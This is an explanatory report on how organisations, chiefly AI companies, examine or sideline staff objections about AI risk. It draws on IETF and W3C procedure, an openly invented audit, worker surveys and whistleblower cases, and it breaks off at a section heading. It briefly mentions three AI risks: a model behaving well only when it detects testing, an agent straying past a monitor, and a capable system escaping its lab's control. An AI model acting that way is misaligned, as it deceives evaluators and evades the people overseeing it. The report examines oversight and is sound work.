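# Whether objections about AI risk are examined or set aside inside organisations

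## What counts as addressing an objection

An objection about AI risk is a stated reason to think that a plan, system or decision is unsafe or insufficiently controlled. People who build and deploy AI raise such objections in their ordinary work. A researcher may argue that the tests on a new model missed a dangerous ability. An engineer may doubt that a monitor would notice an AI agent (a model that acts on its own over many steps) straying outside its task. The organisation can then check whether the person is right, or it can thank them, note the point and carry on without checking. Most people present at the time could not say which of these had happened.

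The problem is older than AI. Management researchers study part of it as employee "voice", which means raising concerns or suggestions at work. Technical standards bodies have had to spell out what they owe an objector, because they rely on participants from rival companies whom nobody can order to accept a decision. Two useful examples are the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's protocols, and the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes standards for the web.

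### Five stages

An objection can pass through five stages, and a person who was not in the room can look for a trace of each.

1. Raised: the objector has given the objection, with a reason, to someone who has a part in the decision. The trace is a message, a comment in a document or a line in the minutes. Grumbling at lunch to a colleague with no say does not count.
2. Acknowledged: someone with a part in the decision has shown that they heard it. A reply will do, and so will a nod.
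3. Examined: someone has checked the objection against evidence or argument that could have shown it to be right. The trace is a piece of work, such as a test or a written analysis, with a name and a date on it.
4. Decided on: whoever has the authority has chosen what to do, knowing what the examination found. The trace is a decision record, a written note of the decision, the objections to it and the answer to each.
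5. Reported back: the objector has received the decision and the reasons for it.

An organisation has addressed an objection when it has examined it and answered it with reasons, whether or not the decision changed.

The last stage, replying to the person who raised the objection, is central to W3C's definition. Philippe Le Hegaret quoted the consortium's 2005 rule when answering a question on a mailing list about the group's procedures. Before a group can call an issue formally addressed, it must send the person who raised it a "public, substantive response". That response should include the rationale, and it is adequate if a W3C reviewer would generally consider it technically sound. A company will rarely want to make its response public, but the rest of the rule is still useful because the objector is usually the person best placed to notice that the answer misses the point.

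Groups sometimes work on an objection without reporting back to the person who raised it. Van Kesteren (2011) had filed a formal objection to a W3C specification on web accessibility and had received no email about how the group had dealt with it. He learned that someone had worked on it only when he happened to come across a public document that discussed his comment.

### The test for examination

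Acknowledging an objection takes little effort, so the third stage, examination, matters most. A group has examined an objection if the person who raised it accepted the group's restatement of it, a named person took responsibility for it, that person looked for evidence that could have confirmed it, and the result was available before the decision took effect.

Restating the objection guards against answering a similar but easier one. *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (Resnick, 2014) describes how to do this. The IETF works by "rough consensus" instead of voting, and a chair can declare rough consensus over a remaining objection once the group has truly considered it. A chair who thinks the group has reached that point should describe the one objection heard so far, name the person who made it, say that the group has answered it, and ask whether anyone has a different objection. The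 objector can then reply that the chair has misunderstood the grounds. Resnick holds that the group must still deal with a substantive issue after the person who raised it has left, and in that case a colleague who understands the objection can check the restatement.

An objection needs a named person responsible for it, because if everyone just promises to "bear it in mind", nobody will notice when nothing is done. That person needs access to the relevant data and, where the team is big enough, should not be the one whose work is under criticism.

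Most doubtful cases depend on whether the evidence offered in reply could have confirmed the objection. Suppose someone objects that a model behaves well only when it recognises that it is being tested. A test disguised as ordinary use could confirm this, but rerunning the same tests and reporting a pass could not, because the objector already predicted a pass. Where no experiment is possible, an argument may be enough, provided it responds to the reason given for the objection. Resnick explicitly says that a chair may not rely instead on a large number of people saying the objection isn't valid, because that would be a vote.

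As for timing, a decision takes effect when it becomes difficult or impossible to reverse. A company can withdraw a model that it runs on its own servers, though with some difficulty, but it cannot recall one whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) the public has downloaded. Under W3C's template for reports on formal objections, if a decision has already had consequences by the time a council overturns it, the objection does not count as fully addressed until the responsible parties have mitigated those consequences. This is a sensible rule for repair, but a check made after the decision has taken effect is still late.

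An objection can be addressed in two minutes if a colleague finds the disputed figure in the log during the meeting and the objector agrees that it settles the matter. Addressing an objection doesn't guarantee the right answer, since a careful group can still misjudge its evidence.

### Four outcomes

An objection may end up accepted, overruled or sidelined, or the person who holds it may never raise it.

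In August 2026, OpenAI accepted a concern about one of its own models. It announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, after several days of internal tests and expert assessments, it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, an upcoming model. Under the company's own rules, a model that reaches the critical level needs safeguards even while it is still in development. OpenAI then halted some internal activities involving a new model, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office in the US Congress. The concern arose from evidence, which makes it easier to accept than a suspicion raised by a lone colleague before tests have begun.

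Resnick invents an example of an overruled objection. One participant argues that protocol Y is cleaner than protocol X and easier to program. The others agree, but reply that a great deal of existing code resembles X and that an untested design might fail to work with other systems, a risk they judge to outweigh the elegance. The objector remains unconvinced and the group goes ahead with X. The group still addressed the objection properly, because it conceded what was true in it, weighed it and gave its reasons. Judging an organisation by how often objectors get their way would wrongly count this as a failure.

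An objection is sidelined when someone raised it, and others perhaps acknowledged it, but nobody examined it before the decision took effect. In another of Resnick's examples, a few participants warn that a protocol will congest the network and has no way to back off when it does. Nobody on the mailing list replies, and a hundred people then write in to say that the document is ready. The group still has no consensus, because a group may go ahead despite issues it has "purposely dismissed, but not ones that have been ignored".

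Objections that nobody raises do not appear in the minutes. NYU Stern's *Research in the News* describes a study of 40 employees at knowledge companies, most of whom had concerns, on matters from workflow to ethics, that they had not raised with their supervisors. One of them explained, "Even if I did comment on the issue, it was unlikely to change anything."

A change of plan does not show that an objection was examined. Bjoern Hoehrmann, a reviewer of a W3C draft, complained that the working group had told him of "some changes" without saying what they were, so he could not judge whether the response was technically sound. A launch may also be delayed by a shortage of servers while nobody reads an objection to its safety. Under this report's definitions, that objection is sidelined, even though the objector got the delay they wanted.

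Agreement misleads in the same way, because a chair can find it when participants have merely stopped objecting. Resnick describes participants who still think a proposal is deeply flawed but are too tired to keep arguing, and say "Forget it, do what you want". He also describes pairs who each drop an objection to the other's proposal, so that both proposals go in, leaving two problems where there might have been one.

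### Voice, silence and the nod

The word "voice" comes from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Hirschman asked what people do when an organisation they belong to, or buy from, gets worse. They can leave, which is exit, or stay and try to change it by complaining, which is voice. Loyalty makes them slower to leave and so gives voice more of a chance. The political theorist Brian Barry objected in 1974 that whether to leave and whether to speak are separate choices, since a person can stay and say nothing.

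Morrison and Milliken (2000) argued in *Organizational silence* that powerful forces in many organisations cause employees to withhold information about potential problems, and that this happens across whole workforces, so individual timidity cannot explain it. In a shorter account, *Sounds of Silence*, they name two beliefs behind it, that speaking up brings repercussions and that it makes no difference. Of the working MBA students they interviewed, 85 percent had at some time felt unable to speak up about a concern at work. Business students are a convenient sample and "at some time" is a low bar, so the figure does not measure how many concerns go unspoken. But it is enough to make an empty list of objections ambiguous, since the plan may have been sound or people may have learned not to bother objecting.

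*Complaint!* (2021), by the feminist scholar Sara Ahmed, is about how they learn it. According to the LSE Review of Books (2022), the book draws on 18 written statements and on interviews with 40 students, academics, researchers and administrators who had been involved in formal complaints. Ahmed's earlier post on her blog feministkilljoys, *Nodding as a Non-Performative* (2019), set out part of the argument. A student told her head of department that other students were harassing her: "He seemed to take it on board, he was listening; he was nodding." After a week and a half she was still waiting for news.

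Ahmed calls such a nod a "non-performative". Philosophers of language call words "performative" when saying them brings about what they name, as with a promise. A non-performative has the same form but not the effect. The nod leads the complainant to believe that someone has taken the matter on when nobody has. An academic in the same post said her line manager's yes was "definitely not a yes; it was a 'we'll see'". Another took a complaint of bullying to human resources, where a staff member told her that she had a case. The director saw her the same day, mentioned similar complaints and told her that the equity office would follow up. After that, her emails went unanswered. All of these responses would count as acknowledgement, but even together they did not amount to examination.

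These are complainants' accounts of harassment and bullying at universities. They can't show how common the pattern is, and a nod at a technical review may be sincere. Ahmed allows that people also nod to encourage a nervous speaker. But two details on feministkilljoys carry over well to technical settings. Two students recalled that the staff who heard their complaint wrote down "one or two lines", if that, and that the mood shifted when one of the students insisted that it was a formal complaint. In another department, students complained about their professors' behaviour, and the same professors convened the meeting to discuss it. Asking what was written down and who is handling the matter now is more useful than asking how the conversation felt.

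Hirschman thought that when people leave an organisation, they take with them the pressure that would have produced complaint. Ahmed finds that complaining can also relieve this pressure, as when people vent at an open meeting and then go home.

### Where objections arise in an AI company

Objections are most often raised in research meetings, the least formal setting, where someone doubts an experiment or a training run and the project lead usually decides on the spot. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding the behaviour its developers want.) According to 卜 (Bu), in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, the guidelines call for a separate team member to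 write a dissenting report on that documentation, and the training team must respond. The head of research or a vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist then review the case, and each of them can veto the run. As written, the guidelines cover most of the test above, but OpenAI was still putting them into practice when it published them.

In a launch review, where a company decides whether to release a system, senior executives usually make the decision. They may take advice from a safety advisory group. At OpenAI, this group reviews separate reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards, assesses the remaining risk and recommends whether the model is safe enough to deploy, as *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the result.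 The committee can also delay a release until safety concerns are resolved, according to an update on voluntary commitments from OpenAI (2025). An objector can therefore persuade the advisory group and still be overruled. Because the group that examines the objection doesn't make the decision, the reasons for the decision also have to pass through more people to reach the objector.

The remaining route is a written message to an executive, who decides what to do with it, starting with whether to pass it on. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists employee escalation among the ways the company may detect a potential safety incident. Staff then assess the incident's severity under a response plan. This process helps someone who has seen something go wrong, but someone who objects to a plan not yet carried out may find that their message fits no category.

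Other companies do this differently. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, treats each company's policy as a distinct approach and finds substantial differences between some of them. Arrangements also change within a company, and outsiders may struggle to learn how. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Anyone tracing what happened to an objection needs to know who held which role when it was raised.

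### Two hard cases

The test cannot be applied to an objection like "I don't trust this model", because there is no evidence to look for. Resnick's advice to chairs helps a little. He suggests asking whether anyone cannot live with the proposal, and then asking for the reasons. In a safety discussion, the useful follow-up is to ask what the objector would expect to see if they were right. If the objector still cannot say after a fair chance to look at the evidence, the group has done what it can and should record the exchange. If nobody asks, the group has sidelined the objection, however vague it was.

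"A fair chance" matters because demanding precision is also an easy way to dismiss people. Worries about an unfamiliar system often start out vague, and the objector may lack the access needed to make them specific. An hour spent reading the model's transcripts with someone from the team might help the objector turn distrust into a claim about a particular behaviour. Whoever controls the transcripts should be responsible for arranging that hour.

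Pointing to an earlier answer is a legitimate way to address an objection the group has already settled, however many people repeat it. Resnick imagines a participant who loses an argument over an algorithm and recruits a hundred people, mostly from the same company, to repeat the demand. The chair reminds each of them what the group concluded and asks, "Do you have further information that indicates something different?" If none of them replies, the chair may go ahead.

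Pointing to an earlier answer addresses an objection only if that answer exists and still applies. "We've been through this" sometimes means that people acknowledged the objection without answering it, in which case it is still open. Even a sound answer can become outdated. When OpenAI accepts a risk under its governance framework, it documents a justification, including the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification may no longer hold. One of its examples is further training that materially changes a model's capabilities. If someone objected to the monitoring of last year's model and raises the same objection about this year's, it needs a new examination because the earlier one tested a different system.

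## How often objections are addressed, and how to measure it

### An audit of forty objections

Suppose an AI company wants to know what happens to the objections its staff raise. An auditor reads three months of minutes, document comments and chat threads from its launch reviews and research meetings, and finds 40 objections. For each one, the auditor looks for a dated record of every stage. The numbers in this log are invented.

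| Stage reached | Objections | Share of all 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Raised | 40 | 100% |
| Acknowledged | 38 | 95% |
| Given a named owner | 22 | 55% |
| Examined before the decision took effect | 14 | 35% |
| Answered with reasons | 12 | 30% |
| Changed the decision | 5 | 12.5% |

Staff acknowledged 95% of objections, but the company addressed only 30%. A manager could truthfully give the board the first figure alone, and the board might well be reassured. The company overruled seven of the 12 objections it addressed, which doesn't count against it, so the bottom row shouldn't be read as a success rate.

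Two objections fit neither category, because someone examined them but nobody gave the objector reasons. The company sidelined the other 26, or 65% of all the objections.

The log also shows at which stage objections were dropped. Sixteen of the 38 acknowledged objections never had an owner, and owners failed to examine another eight. Owners who did examine an objection nearly always reported the result. This company should start by assigning owners, and check that existing owners have time to examine their objections.

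If the company only cares about those three months, 30% is the whole answer. Usually it wants to know how its process treats objections in general, and for that purpose 40 is a small sample. A standard way to express the uncertainty is the Wilson score interval. For a share p in a sample of n, its ends are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.3 and n = 40, the interval runs from about 18% to 45%. So the company can be fairly confident that it addresses fewer than half of its objections, but it can't tell whether it addresses one in five or two in five.

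Chance variation matters most when someone claims an improvement. Suppose the company addresses 12 of 40 objections in one quarter and 18 of 40 in the next. If nothing about the process had changed, a gap at least that large would still occur about one time in six. The second quarter would need about 21 to pass the usual 5% significance threshold. Pooling a year of similar quarters, with 48 of 160 objections addressed, narrows the confidence interval to roughly 23% to 38%.

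Even that is optimistic if the objections came in groups. Ten objections raised at one launch review, under one chair and one deadline, will tend to be addressed or set aside together, so they provide less information than ten from separate meetings.

### What the log leaves out

The auditor can only count objections that left a trace, and the ones people dropped fastest are the least likely to have left one. To estimate how many are missing, the auditor can privately ask attendees to list the objections they remember making or hearing. Suppose the log has 40 entries, and attendees list 30 objections, 20 of which match entries in the log. The log then contains two-thirds of the objections attendees listed, which suggests that its 40 entries are two-thirds of a total of about 60. Ecologists estimate fish populations in the same way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the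 next.

The method assumes that objections in the minutes are no easier to remember than others. They probably are easier to remember, so the true total is probably above 60. With a total of 60, the share addressed falls from 30% to 20% if nobody examined the missing 20.

Objections that people held but never voiced need a separate count, since nobody had the chance to address them. The auditor can ask about them in the same private conversation. Adding them to the 40 would confuse a failure to raise objections with a failure to answer them.

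Once managers are judged on any such measure, people will also be tempted to game it. The easiest way is to log only the objections they can answer quickly. Publishing the number of objections next to the percentage makes this visible, because a rise from 30% to 80% is not an improvement if the log has shrunk from 40 entries to 10. Another way is to write a one-line answer and mark the objection as addressed. The best check on that is to show a sample of answers to the people who objected.

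### What software workers report

No large published audit of this kind appears to exist for software companies, so most of the evidence comes from asking workers what happened to them. Three surveys did this, with differently worded questions.

In *Who Speaks for Ethics?*, Olson, Fischer and colleagues (2025) surveyed 217 software practitioners through Prolific, a site that pays people to answer questionnaires. They defined an ethical concern as any software practice, decision or feature that could harm society or users, which covers safety objections to AI as well as concerns such as privacy and accessibility. The 123 respondents who saw such issues in their employer's software answered questions about what they had been able to do about them.

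Engprax, a Scottish company that sells software audits and investigations, published a British survey on retaliation in a 2023 press release, *75% of software engineers faced retaliation last time they report wrongdoing*. The polling firm Survation questioned 280 engineers, and 53% had suspected wrongdoing at work. According to Computer Weekly's *Software engineers worry about speaking out*, 116 had reported wrongdoing to their employers.

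The oldest of the three, *Tech workers call time on moving fast and breaking things* (2019), summarises a survey by the British think tank Doteveryone of more than 1,000 people in technology roles. Of these, 28% had seen decisions about a technology that they felt could have negative consequences for people or society. Among those working in AI, 59% had worked on products they felt might be harmful.

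| Survey | Who answered | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olson and colleagues | 123 who saw ethical issues | Felt that their opinions on these issues were valued | 61% |
| | 122 of the same group | Rarely or never gave their view to senior colleagues | 19% |
| | 121 of the same group | Rarely or never had the ability to intervene | 25% |
| | 116 of the same group | Sharing their view rarely or never influenced the product | 27% |
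| Engprax | 116 who had reported wrongdoing | Faced retaliation the last time they did so | 75% |
| Doteveryone | Those who had raised concerns about potentially harmful product decisions | Were happy with the outcome | 79% |

None of these questions establishes whether anyone examined the concern. The question about influence on the product comes closest, but it can miss objections that were examined and count ones that weren't. A practitioner whose objection the team tested carefully and then overruled would truthfully report no influence. This happened with seven of the 12 addressed objections in the invented log. Another practitioner might see the product change for an unrelated reason and credit their own objection.

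A different mix of respondents would probably also have changed the 27%, because Black and South Asian respondents were significantly more likely than White respondents to report that their feedback had influenced the product. Olson and colleagues aimed their second round of recruitment at women, people from the Global South, and Black, Indigenous and other people of colour. Black women in the Global South and White men in the Global North together made up more than half of the respondents.

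They also found that people who often gave senior colleagues their views tended to say that those views often had an effect. The rank correlation was 0.585, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. People whom managers ignore tend to stop talking, as the earlier research on silence found, and that would produce the same correlation, so the result doesn't show that speaking up more often gives people more influence.

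The retaliation figure is alarming, but it comes from only 116 people, so sampling uncertainty alone gives a range of about 66% to 82%. It is also weak evidence of whether objections are examined, because a company can investigate a report, find it correct and still punish the person who made it, or treat an objector courteously without ever looking at the evidence. Retaliation does affect whether people raise later objections. Fear of retaliation from management was the most common reason Engprax found for staying silent, cited by 59% of those who had done so. That percentage may rest on very few people, since about 148 of the 280 had suspected wrongdoing and 116 had reported some, which could leave only 30 or so who never reported any. Sixteen percent of engineers had no dedicated procedure for reporting problems, according to ITPro's *Workplace retaliation is stopping software engineers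 from speaking out over malpractice*.

Doteveryone's 79% is the best evidence in these surveys against the idea that technology companies usually brush concerns aside, but it has weaknesses. It combines people who raised concerns inside the company with people who took them outside. Someone could also be happy with the outcome after, for example, a sympathetic hearing that led to nothing, while some objectors who received a full and fair answer will have been unhappy with it. And nearly a fifth of those who had seen a potentially harmful decision left their jobs as a result, rising to 27% in AI.

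Three-quarters of Survation's engineers suffered retaliation, while nearly four-fifths of the other group were content, probably in part because the two groups had raised different kinds of concern. Survation asked about wrongdoing, which included fraud, bribery and discrimination as well as health and safety risks. Reporting fraud means accusing somebody, whereas saying that a product might make people lonely or that a release needs more testing usually doesn't. Most objections to an AI system are closer to the second kind, so the 75% figure is likely to overstate the danger of raising one in an ordinary technical review, though it may be about right for someone who says that a colleague falsified the tests.

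The retaliation survey's practice of asking about the last occasion is worth copying. People can usually recall a single recent event better than they can average over several years, and specifying the event keeps them from choosing their most dramatic story. A staff survey at an AI company could ask employees about the last safety objection they raised, including whether anyone looked for evidence that it was right, whether that happened before the decision took effect, and what reasons they received. The answers would still give only the employees' side, but they would at least be about how objections were handled.

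### What happened to particular concerns

Percentages don't show how an objection gets from one stage to the next. In *It's about power*, Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) surveyed 115 software engineers and interviewed 21 of them. They looked for people who had had ethical concerns, recruiting through Twitter, message boards, a developer meetup and the blog of the programming site Stack Overflow. They explain that this self-selection rules out any claim about how common a concern is. It also rules out claims about how often companies resolve one. But the engineers' accounts describe in detail what happened after a concern arose.

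One engineer noticed a possible fault in software that simulated construction cranes. There had been several high-profile crane accidents, so his colleagues were anxious to get the simulations right. They carried out a big investigation and traced the problem to a data entry error. In other work, the same engineer objected to rounding the GPS coordinates of properties being assessed for insurance, because the rounding would wrongly deny some people cover. He proposed sending borderline properties for a further check instead of giving them a yes or no. The client cut him off and said she didn't care, and his manager threatened to fire him if he didn't do the work. He was presumably about as good at explaining a problem in both cases, but in the first his colleagues already wanted to know whether something was wrong.

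An engineer working on hospital software thought that a rushed update would put patients at risk. He refused to cooperate and told his manager to write him up or fire him. Management then reassessed whether the update was necessary. An audit should record that management examined the objection, but also that the engineer had to risk his job first. If an organisation only examines objections from people prepared to lose their jobs, it will miss most of what its staff know.

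Other accounts are hard to classify. A machine learning researcher was worried about bias and surveillance from a project on facial identification, which means working out who is in a picture. He persuaded his managers to switch to verification, which checks whether two pictures show the same person, by arguing that the team was too short-staffed for identification, the harder project. He got the decision he wanted, but the account doesn't show that anyone examined the risk of surveillance. His argument would also have stopped applying if the team had hired enough people.

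In another case, an engineer's manager wanted a workplace app to show where employees were at all times. The engineer pointed out that most of them had installed it on their personal phones, and the manager agreed that the company couldn't monitor people's comings and goings. The engineer then suggested switching off the tracking whenever someone left the site, but the manager refused because it was too much work. One auditor might call this an overruled objection, since the manager accepted the point and gave a reason for not acting on it. Another might call it sidelined, since nobody had examined how much work the fix would take or weighed that against the harm. The second reading fits the definition of examination better, but the first is defensible.

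For this reason, two auditors should classify the log separately and report how often they disagree. If one finds 10 addressed objections among the 40 and the other finds 14, the result is a range of 25% to 35%, before adding any uncertainty from the small sample. Where they disagree, it helps to ask the objector, who may know about a check that never reached the minutes.

Widder and colleagues also found that the outcome depended on the scope of the concern. Engineers were most likely to get bugs resolved, because fixing them usually suited the organisation anyway. Concerns about a whole product, or about the company's reason for existing, were much harder to resolve. One interviewee at a payday lender never saw the point of raising his concern, since it amounted to asking the founders to shut the company down.

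A single percentage can hide which kinds of objections a company addresses. Suppose 15 of the 40 objections in the invented log concerned narrow defects and 25 concerned whether to release a system at all. If the company addressed 10 of the first group and two of the second, the overall rate would still be 30%, but the rate would be 67% for defects and only 8% for objections to a release. Anyone auditing an AI company should report the two rates separately, because the second group contains most of the objections that executives would rather not hear.

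### The gap between speaking and being answered

In a far larger survey, England's National Health Service (NHS) asks staff separately whether they would feel safe raising a concern and whether they are confident that the organisation would address it. The software surveys tend not to separate the two clearly. In autumn 2025, 751,088 people responded from the NHS's 206 trusts, the bodies that run hospitals, ambulances and other services (NHS, 2026).

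| Subject | Feel safe or secure speaking up | Confident that the organisation would address it |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe clinical practice | 71.10% | 55.49% |
| Anything that concerns them | 60.29% | 47.59% |

On clinical practice the gap is almost 16 percentage points. Even if everyone who expects action also feels secure speaking up, at least about 16% of staff would feel secure doing so but aren't confident that it would achieve anything. The share could be as high as about 45% if everyone who lacks confidence in a response still feels secure raising the issue. The published percentages don't allow a narrower estimate. An AI company that asks its own staff both questions can count the people who give each combination of answers, as long as the team is large enough to protect anonymity.

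Employees who believe they can speak freely but doubt that anyone will act are worth knowing about, because the usual remedy of telling them they can speak freely won't help. The company has to show them what happened to earlier objections.

The NHS also asks staff about reports of errors, near misses and incidents. 86.16% agree that their organisation encourages reporting, 67.30% that it takes action to stop the same thing happening again, and 61.02% that staff hear about the changes made. Agreement falls by about 19 percentage points between encouraging reports and acting on them, and by about 6 between acting and giving feedback. The invented audit shows the same pattern, but only because its numbers were chosen to illustrate the point.

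Patient Safety Learning, a British charity, argues that staff may have less reason to report safety concerns when they can't see their organisation acting on them. This is plausible and consistent with the NHS figures, though they don't prove it. The charity correctly describes the remaining staff as people who could not say that they felt secure, or did not express confidence. The percentages count only those who agreed or strongly agreed, so the remainder includes staff who had no view either way, and it would be wrong to say that 52% of NHS staff expect their organisation to ignore them.

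The figures have two bigger limitations. First, they record the expectations of all kinds of staff, many of whom have never raised a serious concern, and those expectations can lag behind changes for better or worse. Second, the response rate was 49%. The large sample reduces random error to about a tenth of a percentage point, but it doesn't correct for differences between people who replied and people who didn't. If those who didn't reply were 10 points less confident that their organisation would address a concern, the true figure would be about five points lower than the published one.

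Comparisons within the survey are more reliable, because the same questions went to everyone. The share of respondents confident that their organisation would address a concern about anything fell from 49.51% in 2024 to 47.59% in 2025, a five-year low. The difference between types of health trust is much larger. At community trusts, 75.91% agreed that their organisation acts to prevent repeats of reported incidents, against 54.79% at ambulance trusts. Even within one health service, a national average would therefore be a poor guide to any one trust. An average across AI companies, if anyone had one, would probably be just as poor a guide to any particular team.

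### What is known about AI companies

No published study appears to have followed objections through meetings at AI companies and counted how many were examined, so nobody can say whether the companies address most objections or few. The surveys of software engineers and health workers show that organisations hear objections without acting on them often enough that it is worth looking for at AI companies too, but the survey figures can't be applied there.

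Access is an obstacle because launch reviews deal with unreleased products and security weaknesses. A company would have to let a researcher read the minutes and trace what happened to each objection. It could also run the audit itself and publish the counts without the confidential details.

Staff surveys may provide some information. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, which supports people inside AI companies who want to raise concerns, has invited employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta to answer an anonymous survey, and it plans to publish a report. The survey includes questions about details only employees would know, to keep outsiders from posing as staff. However, the people who choose to answer may have had unusually good or bad experiences, and a survey can't replace a log of decisions.

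Outsiders know little about the formal routes either. Five of the six companies covered by *Call on AI Companies*, a campaign for greater openness, did not publish their whistleblowing policies at the time. AIWI rates how openly companies describe these policies and report outcomes, but not how well the systems work, so a company could score well even if its staff mistrust them. Counts of formal complaints would also miss doubts that an engineer raises in a research meeting but takes no further.

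Earlier reporting established that people inside AI companies had serious worries. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says* (Perrigo, 2024) described a report that the company Gladstone AI wrote for the US State Department after speaking to more than 200 experts, including employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic. One person thought that their lab lacked adequate measures to keep a highly capable system from escaping its control. Many were considering going public, but expected to lose their influence over later decisions if they did. They shared these concerns privately with Gladstone AI. The article gives no count of how many had also raised them at work, and no account of how their managers responded, so readers can't tell whether a company sidelined an objection or nobody there had heard it.

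The richest public record is a set of case studies by AIWI, which identified more than 70 whistleblowing cases and had published 22 by March 2026. Six are about named people, and 16 summarise anonymous reports. The named people worked at Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Facebook and Tesla, and one of the six also includes Google DeepMind staff who signed a joint call for a right to warn the public.

Four of the six named cases went from internal channels to external ones, and AIWI lists the other two as external only. In announcing the collection, however, AIWI states that people tried internal channels first across all six cases. The more cautious count of four is preferable. The anonymous cases, which reached the public through journalists between March 2025 and February 2026, often include less detail about what happened internally. One of the clearer examples is at xAI, where the safety team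 reportedly raised concerns about exposure to child sexual abuse material and nobody acted on them.

AIWI also reports that all six named cases had some impact on the company, but it counts greater scrutiny from the public or regulators as impact, and that is almost certain once a whistleblower is well known. Some of the changes were more substantial, such as Microsoft's updates to the safety features of an image generator. The collection draws on public sources, and its compilers invited the whistleblowers to comment but did not ask the companies to confirm or dispute the accounts. It is good evidence that objections can go unanswered at these companies, but it does not measure how often this happens.

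### Why public cases cannot give a rate

Readers of such a collection may feel that AI companies set aside nearly every objection. A simple calculation shows that readers would get this impression even if the companies addressed most objections.

Suppose AI company staff raise 1,000 objections in a year, and the companies address 700 and sideline 300. People who received a proper answer seldom go to a journalist, so suppose 1% of the addressed objections become public, compared with 20% of the sidelined ones. The public then hears of seven addressed objections and 60 sidelined ones. Sidelined objections make up about 90% of the public cases, although they were only 30% of the total.

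The 1% and 20% rates are invented, and both are probably much too high for ordinary objections in meetings, but the result depends only on their ratio. Among all the objections, the odds that one was sidelined are 300 to 700. Sidelined objections are 20 times as likely to become public, so the odds among public cases are 6,000 to 700, which is again a probability of about 90%. Rates of 0.01% and 0.2% would produce far fewer public cases, but the same share of them would be sidelined objections.

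The ratio is debatable, because some people go public after the company has examined their objection, overruled it and, in their view, got the answer badly wrong. If 5% of addressed objections became public instead of 1%, there would be 35 of them alongside the 60 sidelined ones. The sidelined share of public cases would then drop to 63%, which is still about twice the true figure.

Estimating how often companies sideline objections from public cases requires knowing how much more likely sidelined objections are to become public than addressed ones. Suppose 90% of public cases involve sidelined objections. If both kinds were equally likely to become public, companies would be sidelining about 90% of objections. If sidelined objections were 100 times as likely to become public, the true share would be about 8%. Collecting more cases in the same way doesn't help, because 6,700 cases would be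 as skewed as 67.

Cases are also selected after they become public. Journalists prefer serious allegations at famous companies, and AIWI then picked the cases that concerned AI safety risks or frontier AI companies. OpenAI accounts for six of AIWI's 16 anonymous cases and xAI for five, but this doesn't show that those two companies handle objections worst. They may have more staff willing to talk, or more reporters asking. AIWI also observes that anonymous reports now far outnumber named ones, but 16 anonymous cases in a year, against six named cases over several years, could reflect more sidelining, more press interest or a more thorough search of recent news.

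Companies' own announcements have the opposite bias. OpenAI told the public when it accepted the concern about Astra's cyber capabilities, but companies have little reason to announce objections their managers never read. Combining the two sets of stories doesn't cancel out the biases, because nobody knows how large either one is. An outsider who wants a rate should ask the company how many objections its launch reviews recorded last year and how many of those someone examined before release, which it can answer only if it has kept count.

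## How an objection is dropped during a meeting

Staff in the invented audit acknowledged 38 of the 40 objections but gave only 22 of them an owner. People can acknowledge an objection and drop it within a minute of hearing it, without anyone refusing to look into it. A colleague says "yeah" and brings up something else, or the chair sums up and moves to the next item. People do these things in every meeting, usually for good reasons, so it is hard to notice when an objection has been dropped this way.

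### Four ways of moving on

Conversation analysts study recordings of talk turn by turn. In *Caveat speaker*, Jefferson (1993), one of the field's founders, examined how listeners show attention to a speaker while shifting to matters of their own. They may briefly acknowledge the speaker just before changing the topic, or comment on or ask about what the speaker said. These responses are all polite, and the speaker may not notice the change of subject until it has happened.

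"Yeah" can be a sign that a listener is getting ready to take over the talking, as Jefferson had earlier described, but it isn't a reliable one. *When Phonation Matters*, a study of telephone calls, points out that "yeah" is sometimes only an acknowledgement, and finds that a creaky "yeah" can go with disagreement or reluctance to continue the topic. An acknowledgement also doesn't show that the listener thinks the speaker is right. Jefferson's *Preliminary notes on abdicated other-correction* describes listeners who could tell that a statement was wrong but let it pass, then gave the same response when the speaker corrected it. An objector who hears "yeah" may therefore need to wait for the next sentence to know what it meant.

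A chair can also end the discussion by summing it up. In *Formulations and the facilitation of common agreement in meetings talk*, Barnes (2007) studied meetings at a medical school, where chairs gave summaries that participants could recognise as referring to the earlier discussion but that glossed over its content. The summaries closed the current topic and let the group move to the next. They also helped people with limited time establish and record what they agreed on.

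A summary has to leave something out, and this can make an objection too vague to dispute or test. "The monitor doesn't check scheduled scripts", for example, might become "some questions about coverage". If the minutes contain only the summary, later readers won't know what to check. Objecting to a summary is also awkward, because the others have often begun to agree with it. Heriot-Watt University researchers recorded one such moment between procurement and sustainability staff. The chair proposed a solution to a question about suppliers, and the participants closed the point by signalling agreement in different ways. Anyone with a remaining doubt would have had to interrupt them.

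An objection can also be deferred with a phrase such as "let's take this offline". People may use the same words whether the objection then goes to someone with the time and data to examine it or nobody follows it up.

Finally, a group can drop an objection by demanding that the objector prove the system is dangerous, then treating a lack of proof as proof of safety. Asking for evidence is reasonable, since nobody can examine an objection without it. But treating a lack of proof as proof of safety is especially unfair to someone whose complaint is that nobody has taken the measurements.

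### An invented launch review

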